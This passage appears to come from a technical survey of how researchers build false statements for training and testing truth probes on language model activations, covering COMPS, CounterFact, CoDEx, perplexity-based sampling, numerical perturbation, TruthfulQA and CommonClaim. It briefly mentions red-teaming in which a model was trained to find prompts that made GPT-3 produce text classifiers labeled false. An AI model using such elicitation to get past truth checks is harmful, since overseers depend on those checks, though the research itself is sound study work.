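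In *COMPS*, Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) measured closeness in three ways. Their dataset pairs a true sentence (for example, that a zebra has stripes) with a false one that gives the same property to a different subject. Although they replaced the subject instead of the object, they also had to choose a close substitute. For each true sentence, they used each measure to pick the most similar concept that lacks the property, and they added a random concept for comparison.

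| Measure | How it works | Substitute for "zebra" | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Distance between two concepts in WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy | Horse | 0.88 |
| Shared properties | Number of properties the two concepts share, divided by the number that at least one of them has | Deer | 0.63 |
| Co-occurrence | Cosine similarity of word vectors computed from which words appear together in text | Giraffe | 0.75 |
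| Random | Any concept without the property | Bat | not measured |

This produced 49,280 pairs covering 521 concepts and 3,645 properties. *XCOMPS* (2025) extends the dataset to other languages, with the same concepts and substitutes.

Misra and colleagues measured surprise directly instead of training probes. They checked whether each of 22 language models gave the property a higher probability after the right concept than after the wrong one. With random substitutes, even the weakest model chose correctly in 71% of pairs. With similar substitutes, the best score was 76%, from GPT-J, a 2021 model with 6 billion parameters. Similar substitutes lowered accuracy by as much as 25 percentage points, and the three measures of similarity gave much the same results.

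In a probe's training data, choosing wrong answers close in meaning to the right ones shrinks the difference in surprise between true and false statements but does not remove it. GPT-J's word probabilities alone were still enough to identify the true sentence in about three quarters of the co-occurrence pairs. A newer model has learned more about zebras and horses, so its probabilities would presumably identify the true sentence more often, and the remaining difference would be larger.

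### CounterFact's false objects

Researchers also train truth probes on CounterFact, a dataset whose false statements can look close to the true ones. One example is the statement that Pierre Curie, a physicist, worked in medicine. Meng and colleagues (2022) built the dataset in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test methods for changing a fact stored in a model. They wanted the changes to be difficult, so they aimed for false statements that were initially much less probable under the model than the true ones.

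Each of the 21,919 records starts from a true fact in ParaRel, a collection of facts and sentence templates. Meng and colleagues took the false object from a weighted random sample of ParaRel facts with the same relation. If the true object is physics, for example, the false one is another field of work, but the sampling isn't designed to pick fields close to physics. This is random substitution restricted by type, much like Azaria and Mitchell's method of drawing from the same column.

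Before any editing, GPT-2 Medium gave the false object a higher probability than the true one in 25.0% of the records tested. The share fell to 22.2% for the larger GPT-2 XL and 16.3% for GPT-J, the largest of the three. These old models often had not learned the right answer. If the trend continues, the same false statements will be less probable under a better model. A fixed dataset can therefore become easier for a probe even if the probe detects only how improbable a statement is.

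*DePass* (2025) trains logistic regression probes on CounterFact and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The probes often exceed 90% accuracy in the middle and later layers of Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. These models probably assign low probability to most of CounterFact's false objects, so the high scores are weak evidence of how well the probes would classify wrong answers close to the right one.

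### Wrong answers proposed by a model

Researchers working on knowledge graphs faced this problem earlier. A knowledge graph stores facts as subjects, relations and objects, and researchers train models to fill in missing facts. They also need false statements to test these models, but a statement missing from the graph may still be true.

For *CoDEx*, Safavi and Koutra (2020) had five graph-completion models predict objects for known subjects and relations. They kept a prediction if it ranked in a model's top ten, had the same type as the right answer and did not appear in the graph with that subject and relation. They then checked the candidates by hand and used only the false ones. The false statements include that Chopin was a conductor, that American English is an official language of Lesotho and that Vatican City is a member of UNESCO.

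They tested the same five models on these "hard negatives" and on two kinds of random substitution. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models on the small and medium versions of the dataset.

| How the wrong object is chosen | Small version | Medium version |
|---|---|---|
| Every object equally likely | 97.2–97.5% | 97.7–98.6% |
| In proportion to frequency | 91.6–92.7% | 92.0–93.4% |
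| Proposed by a model and checked by hand | 82.9–84.3% | 79.7–82.6% |

Drawing wrong objects by frequency lowered accuracy by about five points, probably in part because a model could no longer do well by rejecting rare objects. Swaps are designed to remove this same object leak. Using wrong answers close to the right one (hard negatives) lowered accuracy by a further 7 to 14 points.

Some of this second drop comes from how Safavi and Koutra selected the statements. They drew the false facts from candidates that the tested models had ranked highly, so the test set is partly a collection of those models' own mistakes. A model not used in the selection might score higher. The same caution applies when a language model helps choose the false statements for a probe of its own activations.

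### Sampling by perplexity

Servedio and colleagues applied this idea to truth probes in 2025. They rebuilt five topics of the True-False dataset, leaving out the scientific facts, which did not come from tables. For each true statement, their method has seven steps:

1. Collect every value that the property takes in the dataset and put each one into the sentence template. The resulting set of candidates, C, includes the true statement.

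2. Use the model under study to compute the perplexity of each candidate c, written PP(c).

3. Keep the fact only if the true statement is among the α|C| candidates with the lowest perplexity, where |C| is the number of candidates. Servedio and colleagues set α to 0.1, so the true statement has to rank in the lowest 10%. They treat this as a sign that the model knows the fact.

4. Keep a false candidate only if PP(c) < (1 + β) · PP(true). They set β to 0.1, so a false statement's perplexity must be less than 1.1 times that of the true one.

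5. Rescale the perplexities to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest values in C:

   NormPP(c) = (PP(c) − min PP) / (max PP − min PP)

6. Turn each rescaled value into a score, then divide by the total score of the remaining candidates to get a probability:

   s(c) = exp(−NormPP(c)), P(c) = s(c) / Σ s(c′)

7. Take at most the ten highest-scoring candidates, narrow them to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to 0.9, and draw one from that group.

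Suppose a property has 40 possible values, each giving one statement. The true statement has a perplexity of 20, two false ones have 18 and 21, and the rest are above 22. The true statement has the second-lowest perplexity, which is within the cut-off rank of 0.1 × 40 = 4, so the fact stays in the dataset. The perplexity limit for false candidates is 1.1 × 20 = 22, which leaves only the two at 18 and 21.

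Their rescaled perplexities are 0 and (21 − 18)/(90 − 18) = 0.042, and their scores are 1 and exp(−0.042) = 0.96. The probabilities are therefore 1/1.96 = 0.51 and 0.96/1.96 = 0.49. Neither reaches 0.9 alone, so both stay in the draw.

As the near-equal probabilities suggest, the scores have little effect on which wrong answer is chosen, and step 4 has most of the effect. The lowest possible score is exp(−1) = 0.37, so even the least plausible of the 40 candidates would have more than a third of the weight of the most plausible.

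The limit in step 4 is also stricter than it looks, because perplexity is a per-token measure. If two ten-token sentences differ in perplexity by a factor of 1.1, the one with the higher perplexity is 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times less probable. A model that assigns a high probability to "France" after "Lyon is a city in" may give every other country of similar length less than a tenth of that probability. No wrong answer is then close enough to meet the limit, so the fact presumably drops out. The filters can therefore remove facts that the model has learned very well, along with those it has not learned.

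They may also remove whole properties. An element's standard state has three possible values, so the cut-off in step 3 is 0.3 of a candidate. Unless the code rounds this up to one, no fact about standard states can pass.

Another side effect of measuring per token is that a long name can score well if most of it is predictable. Suppose the opening of a sentence has five tokens with a total log probability of −15. Adding a one-token country with a probability of 1 in 100 gives a perplexity of about 26. Adding a four-token country gives a perplexity of about 11 if its first token has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other three are certain to follow, as "Herzegovina" nearly is after "Bosnia and". The method therefore treats the second country as far more plausible, even though it is ten times less probable.

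The choice of false answers can also make some objects appear more often than others. Servedio and colleagues found that the models consistently gave low perplexity to certain combinations of property and object, whatever the subject. If a model gives low perplexity to "the United States" in every sentence about where an inventor lived, that answer will appear repeatedly in false statements.

In a hypothetical set of 60 facts, each of six countries is the right answer for ten, and the country the model predicts most often is the wrong answer for 20 of the other 50. That country then appears at the end of 10 true statements and 20 false ones, so a baseline that uses only the object of each statement can reach 58% accuracy.

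Training on some topics and testing on others limits this problem but does not rule it out if two topics share objects. For example, cities and inventors are both paired with countries.

The method produces more plausible falsehoods. The crocodile's false habitat was "various" in the old dataset and is "grassland/savanna" in the new one. For tantalum, whose symbol is Ta, the wrong symbol changed from Cs to Tm. Tm is the symbol for thulium, and it likely has low perplexity because it also starts with T. A probable wrong answer can therefore be close to the right one in spelling without being close in meaning.

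### Results on the near misses

Servedio and colleagues trained probes of Azaria and Mitchell's design on the old and new datasets, always leaving out the topic used for testing. The table shows accuracies for Llama 2 7B at layer 16. The last column gives the 95% sampling margin for the old probe on the new set, calculated from the number of statements.

| Topic | Statements in new set | Old probe, old set | Old probe, new set | New probe, new set | Margin |
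|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 674 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.93 | ±0.02 |
| Inventions | 336 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.80 | ±0.04 |
| Elements | 118 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 | ±0.08 |
| Animals | 116 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.63 | ±0.09 |
| Companies | 326 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.83 | ±0.05 |
| Average | | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.77 | |

The city result is good evidence that the probe detects more than how probable a sentence is. In the new datasets, true and false statements have similar average perplexities, and the false ones often have the lower value. A probe that detected only probability would therefore score around chance or below, not 0.89. Association is harder to rule out, because a model may link a city more strongly with its own country than with another country that is just as probable in the sentence.

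The animal result suggests the opposite. Accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.58, which is too large a drop to be sampling noise, and with only 116 statements, 0.58 is not clearly better than guessing. Much of the old score on animals may have come from rejecting absurd statements, such as the one about flying zebras. Retraining on near misses raised accuracy to 0.63, but that five-point gain is well within the margin of error.

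The drops for inventions and companies, about nine points each, are also larger than sampling noise would explain. The elements set is too small to distinguish a small drop from no drop.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of closer wrong answers, because the dataset was also filtered for known facts at the same time. If the filter works as intended, it removes facts that the model never learned, which no probe could classify reliably. Removing them should raise accuracy, so closer wrong answers may lower accuracy more than the table suggests. But the filter also changed the mix of properties within each topic. The animal set shrank from 1,008 statements to 116, and the remaining statements may concern harder properties than those removed. Testing the old false statements on only the remaining facts would separate the effect of the filter from that of the closer wrong answers.

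It is also unclear how well the filter identifies known facts. With 200 countries to choose from, the right one passes if it ranks in the top 20. Servedio and colleagues warn that models often give similar perplexities to sentences they saw in training and those they did not.

They conclude that probes can generalise to statements with similar perplexities, since old and new training data gave mostly comparable results. The averages at layer 16 support this, but the result on animals was poor. The benefit of retraining also depends on the layer. At layer 24, probes trained on the old data averaged 0.71 on the new statements, while those trained on the new data averaged only 0.64. One possible reason is that the new dataset has only 1,570 statements, 43% of them about cities, which leaves fewer than 900 for training a probe that will be tested on cities.

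OPT-6.7b did worse than Llama 2 7B, with a best average of 0.65 on near misses, at layer 20. On animals at layer 16, the old probe scored 0.38, about two and a half standard errors below chance. A probe that detected surprise could do this, since it would score a false statement higher than the true one when the false one had lower perplexity. But the table has 100 topic scores, so one or two low outliers would be unremarkable.

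### Answers the model gets right half the time

Even when the wrong answer is close to the right one, the false statement still follows a fixed template, and the model did not write it. Servedio and colleagues therefore built a second kind of dataset from the model's own answers to TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with reference answers.

They showed the model ten example questions with full-sentence answers, then had it answer each new question ten times, picking words at random according to their probabilities so that the answers could vary. Another model, GPT-4o mini, compared each answer with the reference and labeled it correct or incorrect. They discarded very short answers and kept a question only if more than 40% and less than 60% of the remaining answers were correct. If all ten answers were usable, exactly five had to be correct.

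This selection also largely prevents a probe from scoring well by recognising easy questions. In an unfiltered set, most answers to easy questions are correct, but here about half the answers to every question are wrong. Both the true and the false statements are also sentences probable enough for the model to have generated them.

The probes did poorly when Servedio and colleagues treated each quiz website as a topic and left one out at a time. At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the average accuracy was 0.59, and accuracy for single websites ranged from 0.54 to 0.65. Adjusting the threshold did not help. The best average for OPT-6.7b was 0.58. Datasets made in the same way from SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA gave similar results.

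Labeling mistakes by GPT-4o mini are unlikely to be the main reason. If a fraction e of the labels were wrong at random, a probe with a real accuracy of 0.9 would score 0.9 − 0.8e. For the score to fall to 0.59, nearly 40% of the labels would have to be wrong.

It is harder to tell whether the probe is weak or the model has not learned the answers. Servedio and colleagues assume that a mixture of right and wrong answers means the model has learned the fact but tends to make things up. That is sometimes plausible, since random word choice can produce an answer other than the model's most probable one. But a model that has not learned which of two kings fought a battle could also name each of them half the time. Its activations might then contain nothing that distinguishes the right name from the wrong one, in which case even an ideal probe would do no better than chance.

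The observed accuracy of 0.594 has a wide range of possible explanations. Suppose the model can distinguish right from wrong answers for a share k of the questions, and an ideal probe is always correct on those and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, which equals 0.594 when k is about 0.19. The result is therefore equally consistent with an ideal probe on a model that can distinguish the answers for about a fifth of the questions, and with a model that can do so for all of them but a probe that detects little of this distinction in the activations.

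Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a probe with only two classes must label every statement true or false, even when the model has too little information about it. They found that one such probe classified these statements with high confidence. Low accuracy on TriviaQA might therefore reflect a mix of questions on which the probe works and questions about which the model has too little information for either label to be meaningful.

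An independent test of the model's knowledge, such as P(True), would help. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses P(True) alongside probes. After six worked examples, the researcher gives the model a statement and asks whether it is correct (A) or incorrect (B). The score is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)), where p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities of the two letters. If this score separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the probe did, the model would evidently have information that the probe missed. If both were near chance, the result would be ambiguous, since a model may have the information and still fail to use it when asked. That is a real possibility for small, old models, because OPT-6.7b answered such questions little better than chance in Azaria and Mitchell's experiments.

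Testing a newer model would not necessarily raise the score. A stronger model answers more questions correctly every time, but the selection rule removes those questions. The remaining questions are again ones the model answers inconsistently, so its dataset may be as hard for a probe as Llama 2's.

### When the wrong answer is true

The closer an answer intended as false is to the right one, the more likely it is to be correct too. Suppose a fact has one valid answer besides the one in the table, and the property has 200 possible values. A random draw picks the other valid answer about 0.5% of the time. If the dataset maker instead draws at random from the ten closest values, and the other valid answer is among them, the chance rises to 10%. In general, if v of the m closest values are also valid answers, the chance of picking one is v/m.

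If a question has another valid answer, that answer is quite likely to be among the closest, because two true answers to the same question often resemble each other in meaning. A language model also tends to give true statements higher probabilities than false ones, so a search for probable falsehoods will find truths that the table left out. This problem gets worse as models learn more. Sundback, the Swedish-born inventor, is a typical case, since "the United States" is both true and highly probable.

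Misra and colleagues describe a gap in the source data for COMPS that shows how bad the problem can get. The data came from 123 people who listed properties of everyday things. They listed breathing for only 6 of the 152 animals, and earlier researchers had counted every unlisted property as false. Under that rule, 515 of the 521 concepts in COMPS would have counted as unable to breathe, including 146 animals. A random draw from the 515 would pick an animal 28% of the time. Choosing the concept most similar to a breathing animal would almost always pick another animal, so nearly all the supposedly false statements made this way would be true. COMPS avoids this by using a version of the data in which people had filled such gaps by hand.

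Accidental truths affect both training and testing. If 10% of the statements labeled false are true, the average difference in truth between the two classes shrinks by 10%, and so does the truth component of a difference-in-means direction. In testing, half the statements are labeled false, so 5% of all the labels are wrong and a perfect probe would score only 95%.

Labeling errors could explain part of the results on near misses. If 5% of the labels in the new inventions set were wrong, a probe with a real accuracy of 0.88 would appear to score 0.95 × 0.88 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.84, which would account for nearly half of the fall from 0.88 to 0.79. The actual error rate is unknown, and Servedio and colleagues say their datasets would benefit from more thorough human checking. Even the crocodile's false habitat is debatable, since Nile crocodiles live in rivers that cross the African savanna.

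Hand-checking catches many of these errors, as Safavi and Koutra showed with CoDEx. Two outside annotators labeled 100 of the candidates and agreed with Safavi and Koutra's labels 89.5% of the time on average. In 81% of the disagreements, Safavi and Koutra had said "true" and the annotator "false", so they usually erred on the side of discarding doubtful candidates. For about two in every 100 candidates, they said "false" and an annotator said "true".

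But their instructions also created some doubtful labels. Annotators had to choose "false" if they found no clear support for a claim, although a lack of evidence does not make a claim false. They also had to mark "guitarist" as false for a musician known mainly as a singer, even if that person plays the guitar. Training on ordinary text would not teach a language model this convention, so a probe that correctly detects truth would be marked wrong on such statements.

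## Changing a number

Azaria and Mitchell made a false statement about hydrogen by changing its atomic number from 1 to 34. Unlike a wrong country, a wrong number is wrong by a definite amount, and in numerical perturbation the dataset maker chooses that amount. The method suits facts a model has to recall, such as atomic numbers, birth years and populations, rather than comparisons such as "52 is larger than 37", which the model can check from the sentence alone.

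Azaria and Mitchell took 34 from another row of the periodic table rather than choosing how far off the number should be. Errors made this way are usually large. Two different numbers drawn at random from 1 to N differ on average by (N + 1)/3, which is about 33.7 for the numbers 1 to 100. Among all 118 elements, the average difference is about 40 and only about one wrong number in six is within 10 of the right one, so near misses, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 2, are uncommon.

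A model can reject most random numbers with only a rough idea of an element's place in the periodic table. If it has learned that gold is a heavy element, it can reject 12 as gold's atomic number, but to reject 78, it must know that the number is 79. An advantage of drawing numbers at random is that the numbers alone reveal little about the labels, because every wrong number is the real atomic number of some element (34 is selenium's) and all of them are equally likely to be drawn. A dataset maker who calculates the wrong numbers instead loses this advantage.

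### A leak from simple addition

Suppose the true statements contain the numbers 1 to 100, once each, and the dataset maker makes a false version of each by adding a random whole number from 1 to 10 to its number. On average, 5.5 of the 100 false statements will have a number above 100. A rule that labels statements false if their number is above 100, and true otherwise, is right about all 100 true statements and, on average, 5.5 false ones. Its average accuracy is about 53% (105.5 out of 200), the highest possible for a rule that uses only the number.

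The leak grows as the range of numbers shrinks. If the numbers run from 1 to N and the errors average m, the rule scores 1/2 + m/(2N), as long as no error exceeds N. With the same errors on the numbers 1 to 20, it would score 64%.

Adding or subtracting with equal probability makes the average false number equal to the average true one, but some false numbers still fall outside the range. About 2.75 exceed 100 and another 2.75 fall below 1, such as an atomic number of −6. A rule that rejects numbers below 1 or above 100 again scores about 53%, while a rule with a single cut-off scores only 51%.

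The dataset maker can fix this by swapping numbers between facts, which is an object swap with a chosen error size. For errors of exactly one, hydrogen gets atomic number 2 and helium gets 1, lithium gets 4 and beryllium gets 3, and so on. Half the false numbers are too high and half are too low, and each number appears once in the true statements and once in the false ones. For errors of five, the dataset maker swaps 1 with 6, 2 with 7 and so on up to 5 with 10, then starts again at 11.

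### Other cues in the numbers

Years and populations follow patterns that a calculated error can break, as the table shows. One example uses the population of the Turkish town of Akhisar, which *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) gives as 173,026. The other examples are illustrations.

| Choice | Example | What a probe could use instead of truth |
|---|---|---|
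| Same absolute error for every fact | Add 10: atomic number 1 becomes 11, and population 173,026 becomes 173,036 | Implausible values where the true number is small |
| Same relative error for every fact | Add 10%: birth year 1950 becomes 2145 | Years in the future |
| Fixed size | Add 1: the 1996 Summer Olympics become the 1997 Summer Olympics | Last digits that true values rarely have |
| Random size | Add up to 20,000: population 170,000 becomes 183,412 | Lost roundness |
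| Upward only | Atomic number 95 becomes 102 | High values and extra digits |
| Both directions | Atomic number 3 becomes −4 | Values below the real range |
| One digit | Raise the first digit: 173,026 becomes 273,026 | Too few false numbers beginning with 1 |
| Whole value | 173,026 becomes 648,391 | First digits spread too evenly |

Keeping a number the same length does not remove these cues. *NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) replaced numbers in fact-checked claims with random ones of the same length, for example turning 100,000 into 423,823. If 40% of the true numbers in a balanced dataset ended in three zeros and almost none of the random ones did, a rule that checked only for the zeros would reach about 70% accuracy.

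First digits can leak nearly as much. Populations roughly follow Benford's law, under which a number begins with the digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 60% of true figures begin with 1, 2 or 3, compared with a third of random figures of the same length. A rule that labels those figures true and the rest false is right 63% of the time. Using the real population of another town avoids both problems, provided both populations are rounded the same way.

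### When the changed number is still true

Raising Akhisar's population by 1% gives 174,756, which could well be the figure in another year's records. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025), which trained probes to predict birth years and populations from a model's activations, notes that population figures depend more on context than birth years do. Population figures change with political boundaries, inconsistent reporting and approximate wording.

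The change must therefore be larger than s + u/2, where s is the most that reliable sources differ from the table and u is the unit writers round to. For Akhisar, a 3% spread is about 5,190 people, and rounding to the nearest 10,000 can add another 5,000, so the false figure must be off by more than 10,190, or about 6%. The dataset maker should check the size of the change after rounding the false figure, since rounding can move it back towards the true one.

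A false figure needs to be even further from the true one if the quantity grows over time. A town that grows by 2% a year is 22% larger after ten years, so a population figure that is 20% too high for one year may be right for a later one. Including the year in the statement helps, though the model may not have learned which figure belongs to which year.

Changing a random digit is particularly risky. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) makes some of its wrong arithmetic results by setting a random digit to a random value. This works for sums, which have only one right answer, if the dataset maker checks that the digit has changed, because the random value matches the original digit one time in ten. If the same method were applied to a population of 173,026, it would pick one of the last three digits half the time, and changing any one of these moves the population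 by no more than 0.6%. Under a tolerance of 1%, at least half the statements would be accidental truths.

Aarnes and Setty allow for approximation when they label claims. Changing "1,025 dollars" to "about 1000 dollars" leaves a claim true, but changing it to "about 1200 dollars" makes it false. They gave models each claim with evidence and asked for a verdict. Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B judged 87% of the original true claims true, but only 72% of the rounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 83% to 61%, while GPT-5 stayed at about 75%. Some models therefore treat an acceptable approximation as an error, and a probe trained on exact figures might do the same.

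### How models represent digits and magnitude

How hard a wrong number is to detect may depend on how the model represents numbers. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) used linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number from the activations of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) did the same with seven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the 2026 paper, the probe's median error for Mistral 7B was 2.3% on made-up questions in a fixed format and 19% on numbers in scientific papers.

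On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 to 11 is the same step as going from 100,000 to 110,000, so relative error is the natural measure. If the dataset maker multiplies half the numbers by 1.5 and divides the other half by 1.5, the average logarithm stays the same. Adding 50% to half and subtracting 50% from the other half lowers it by as much as multiplying every number by 0.87 would, and a linear truth probe could pick up that shift. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the 2.3% figure to probes that overfit a very specific prompt format, and probes trained on truth datasets built from fixed templates are prone to the same overfitting.

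Magnitude is only part of what a model represents. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested whether each digit has its own circle in the activations, with the digit t at the point

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)).

Probes for these circles recovered every digit of 91% of unseen numbers up to 2,000 in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that used a single circle for the whole value recovered under 1%. Levy and Geva caution that models may also represent the same number in other ways.

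Two numbers can therefore be close in value but differ in many digits. Changing 199 to 200 is an error of one that alters all three digits, while changing 833 to 633 is an error of 200 that alters only one digit. About 80% of Llama 3 8B's own mistakes in adding four to eight numbers affect a single digit. On a circle, 9 is next to 0, so changing a 0 to a 9 moves it no further than changing it to a 1. A dataset maker who wants to compare error sizes should record the number of altered digits as well as the difference in value.

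These experiments concern numbers written in the prompt. To reject a false birth year, a model also needs an estimate of the true one, and there is evidence that it forms this estimate before any year appears. Earlier work found that a linear probe can predict a person's birth year from activations. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) builds on this work and predicts the year from Llama 2 7B's activations at the last token of the person's name. The estimate may be accurate to the decade but not to the year. A probe could then detect an error of 40 years, but even an ideal probe would miss an error of one year.

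The model also has to compare its estimate with the number in the text. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, made this comparison outside the model, using two probes. As Gemma 2 2B added three-digit numbers, one probe predicted the first digit the model was about to write and the other predicted the correct first digit, each with over 90% accuracy. Disagreement between the probes flagged most wrong answers. A linear truth probe only adds up separate signals, so it depends on the model to compute the mismatch.

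Sun and colleagues could recover the correct digit even when the model's answer was wrong. By contrast, *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that the right result was easier to read from Llama 3.2 3B when the model answered correctly. When a model answers wrongly, it may sometimes lack the right number or represent it imprecisely.

### False sums in the 2026 paper

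*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* makes false arithmetic statements by raising or lowering the correct answer by a random whole number from 1 to 10, "so that an incorrect answer is not obvious". The numbers in each calculation are below 100, and each of the three arithmetic datasets has 500 true and 500 false statements. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) instead made its false sums clearly wrong so that models could easily detect the errors.

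The relative size of an error of up to 10 depends on the correct answer. The product of 90 and 80 is 7,200, so the largest error is about 0.14% of the answer. For 9/3, which is 3, 35% of the possible wrong answers are negative, although dividing one positive number by another never gives a negative result.

Checking only the last digit is a more general shortcut. Of the 20 possible errors, only +10 and −10 leave the last digit unchanged. A model that worked out just the last digit of 37 + 15 could reject 90% of the wrong answers and accept every right one, which is 95% accuracy on a balanced set. Including more errors that are multiples of ten would make this shortcut less useful.

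The probe evidently learned to detect more than wrong last digits. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on single-operation calculations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three sets of city statements, whose false versions used random countries. Surprise could explain some of this, since a wrong country and a wrong sum are both improbable. But one of the three sets consists of negated statements, where the true statement is often the more improbable one, and the probe must have scored at least 0.86 on that set for the average to be 0.96. This is fairly good evidence that numerical errors and wrong countries share a signal that is not just surprise.

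### The missing test of error size

The 2026 paper never varies the size of the errors in its false statements, so it doesn't show whether a sum that is off by one is harder to classify than a sum that is off by ten. No published experiment seems to have varied the error size for recalled numbers and measured a truth probe's accuracy.

The closest results come from tests in which the model was given the numbers. When Yuchi and colleagues used their probes' magnitude estimates to decide which of two numbers was larger, accuracy fell when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and was at chance when they differed by less than about 15%. Classifiers trained directly on the comparison did better. In Aarnes and Setty's tests, models rejected random replacements more often than altered approximations in only six of eleven setups without worked examples, so larger errors were not reliably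 easier to catch. However, those models were given the evidence, so they did not need to recall the right figure.

A direct test could use the atomic numbers 1 to 100 and have pairs of elements exchange numbers at distances of 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50. All 100 elements can be paired at each of these distances, so each number would appear equally often in true and false statements at every error size. The researcher would train a probe at one distance and test it at the others, keeping all statements about an element and its partner on the same side of the split.

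If a probe is less accurate on small errors than on large ones, the model may encode the number only approximately, or the probe may respond to how far the number is from a plausible value. To help separate these explanations, researchers could first ask the model for each atomic number several times and keep only the elements for which every answer is correct. If the probe still missed off-by-one errors on those elements but detected errors of 50, it would probably be measuring distance rather than truth.

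## Writing false claims from scratch

"Camels store water in twin bags called humps" is false, but many people believe it. Changing an object or a number in a table of facts would rarely produce such a sentence, so a dataset maker needs a person or a model to write it.

The drawback is that true and false statements no longer share a template. They can differ in topic, length, tone, amount of hedging, and use of the word "not", and a probe can pick up any of these differences.

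### Questions that people get wrong

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the best-known collection of popular falsehoods, *TruthfulQA*. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Each question has a set of true reference answers and a set of false ones.

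Lin and colleagues tested their first questions on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used this experience to write another 380 without testing them on the model. More than half the questions therefore target the mistakes of one model from 2020 and may work less well for later models. An outside checker who saw one true and one false answer to each of 100 questions disagreed with 7% of the labels, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the checker's own mistakes.

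Before using the answers to train a truth probe, a researcher has to include the question with each answer or rewrite the answer as a statement that stands on its own, and drop the answers that make no claim. For example, "You will die" is false only as an answer to a question about staring at your reflection in a lake. Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false, but it is not a true statement.

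### Claims that a model writes and people judge

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-3 write the claims for their CommonClaim dataset. They used prompts such as "A weird fact:" and "A counterintuitive fact:", then paid people to label 20,000 of the claims as true, false or neither. Two people labeled each claim.

The instructions told annotators to go by what a typical adult would find accurate, and to choose "false" for a sentence that seemed absurd. The labels therefore record common knowledge, which is not always the same as truth. The sentence about camels comes from this dataset, where it is labeled "true". The statement that the blue whale is the largest animal ever to have lived is labeled "neither", because too few people know it. The instructions also make the labels depend partly on how absurd a claim seems, so a probe that detected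 only absurdity would be doing much the same job as the annotators.

The two annotators agreed on 60.5% of the statements, and for 11.7% one said "true" and the other "false". Marks and Tegmark kept only the statements that both annotators had labeled true or both had labeled false, then dropped surplus true ones to balance the classes. This left 4,450 statements, which *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reuses. Casper and colleagues had counted about 4,400 statements as false, including those that one annotator had marked "neither". About half of these met the stricter rule.

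Requiring agreement removes many doubtful cases, but two people who share a misconception will agree on the wrong label. Some odd statements also remain in the set. "Bananas are believed to be one of the oldest fruits in the world" is labeled "true", but it is a claim about what people believe. Whether "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" is true depends on whether the speaker is a botanist or a cook.

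Two people checked the scientific statements that ChatGPT wrote for Azaria and Mitchell, judging whether each was true rather than whether it was commonly believed. The probe was trained only on template-based statements, so its high accuracy on this topic cannot come from learning differences in how ChatGPT phrases true and false sentences.

The BERT classifier also could not have learned such habits, so its near-chance score is not evidence that they are absent. Training a simple text classifier on some of the scientific facts and testing it on the rest would show whether their wording predicts the labels.

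### Classifiers that get only the claim

People wrote the claims in two other large datasets, CREAK and FEVER. Judging a claim in CREAK, from 2021, takes both common sense and knowledge of a particular person, place or thing. For FEVER, a 2018 fact-checking dataset, annotators wrote claims based on Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for example by negating them or replacing a name.

A system is supposed to judge a FEVER claim by comparing it with evidence from Wikipedia, but in 2019 Schuster and colleagues found that a classifier could predict the labels from the claims alone (recounted in *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026). Negation was the main cue, which is unsurprising because adding "not" is one of the easiest ways to make a true sentence false.

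Schuster and colleagues responded with a symmetric test set, which pairs each claim once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it, so the claim's wording alone doesn't predict the label. This correction doesn't work for truth probes, because their datasets label each claim as true or false about the world, with no separate evidence to change. The dataset maker has to balance the wording across different claims instead.

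Claim-only baselines are also harder to interpret for truth probes, because the probed model is given only the claim too. A capable language model used as the baseline classifier can judge the claim from what it has learned about the world, so a high score could come from knowledge, wording or both.

Classifiers trained on the CREAK dataset learned to detect something besides falsehood. Casper and colleagues trained text classifiers on its 5,779 true and 5,768 false claims. On a validation set, the classifiers averaged 78% accuracy on true claims and 75% on false ones, and some of that accuracy may reflect real knowledge. But when the researchers trained another model to find prompts that would make GPT-3 produce text the classifiers labeled false, the resulting text was mostly abusive, violent or nonsensical. The classifiers labeled 95% of it false, although it showed no particular tendency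 to contain untrue claims.

A better test of wording uses a classifier too simple to store any facts. If that classifier beats chance, knowledge cannot be the reason.

### Picking the right answer without the question

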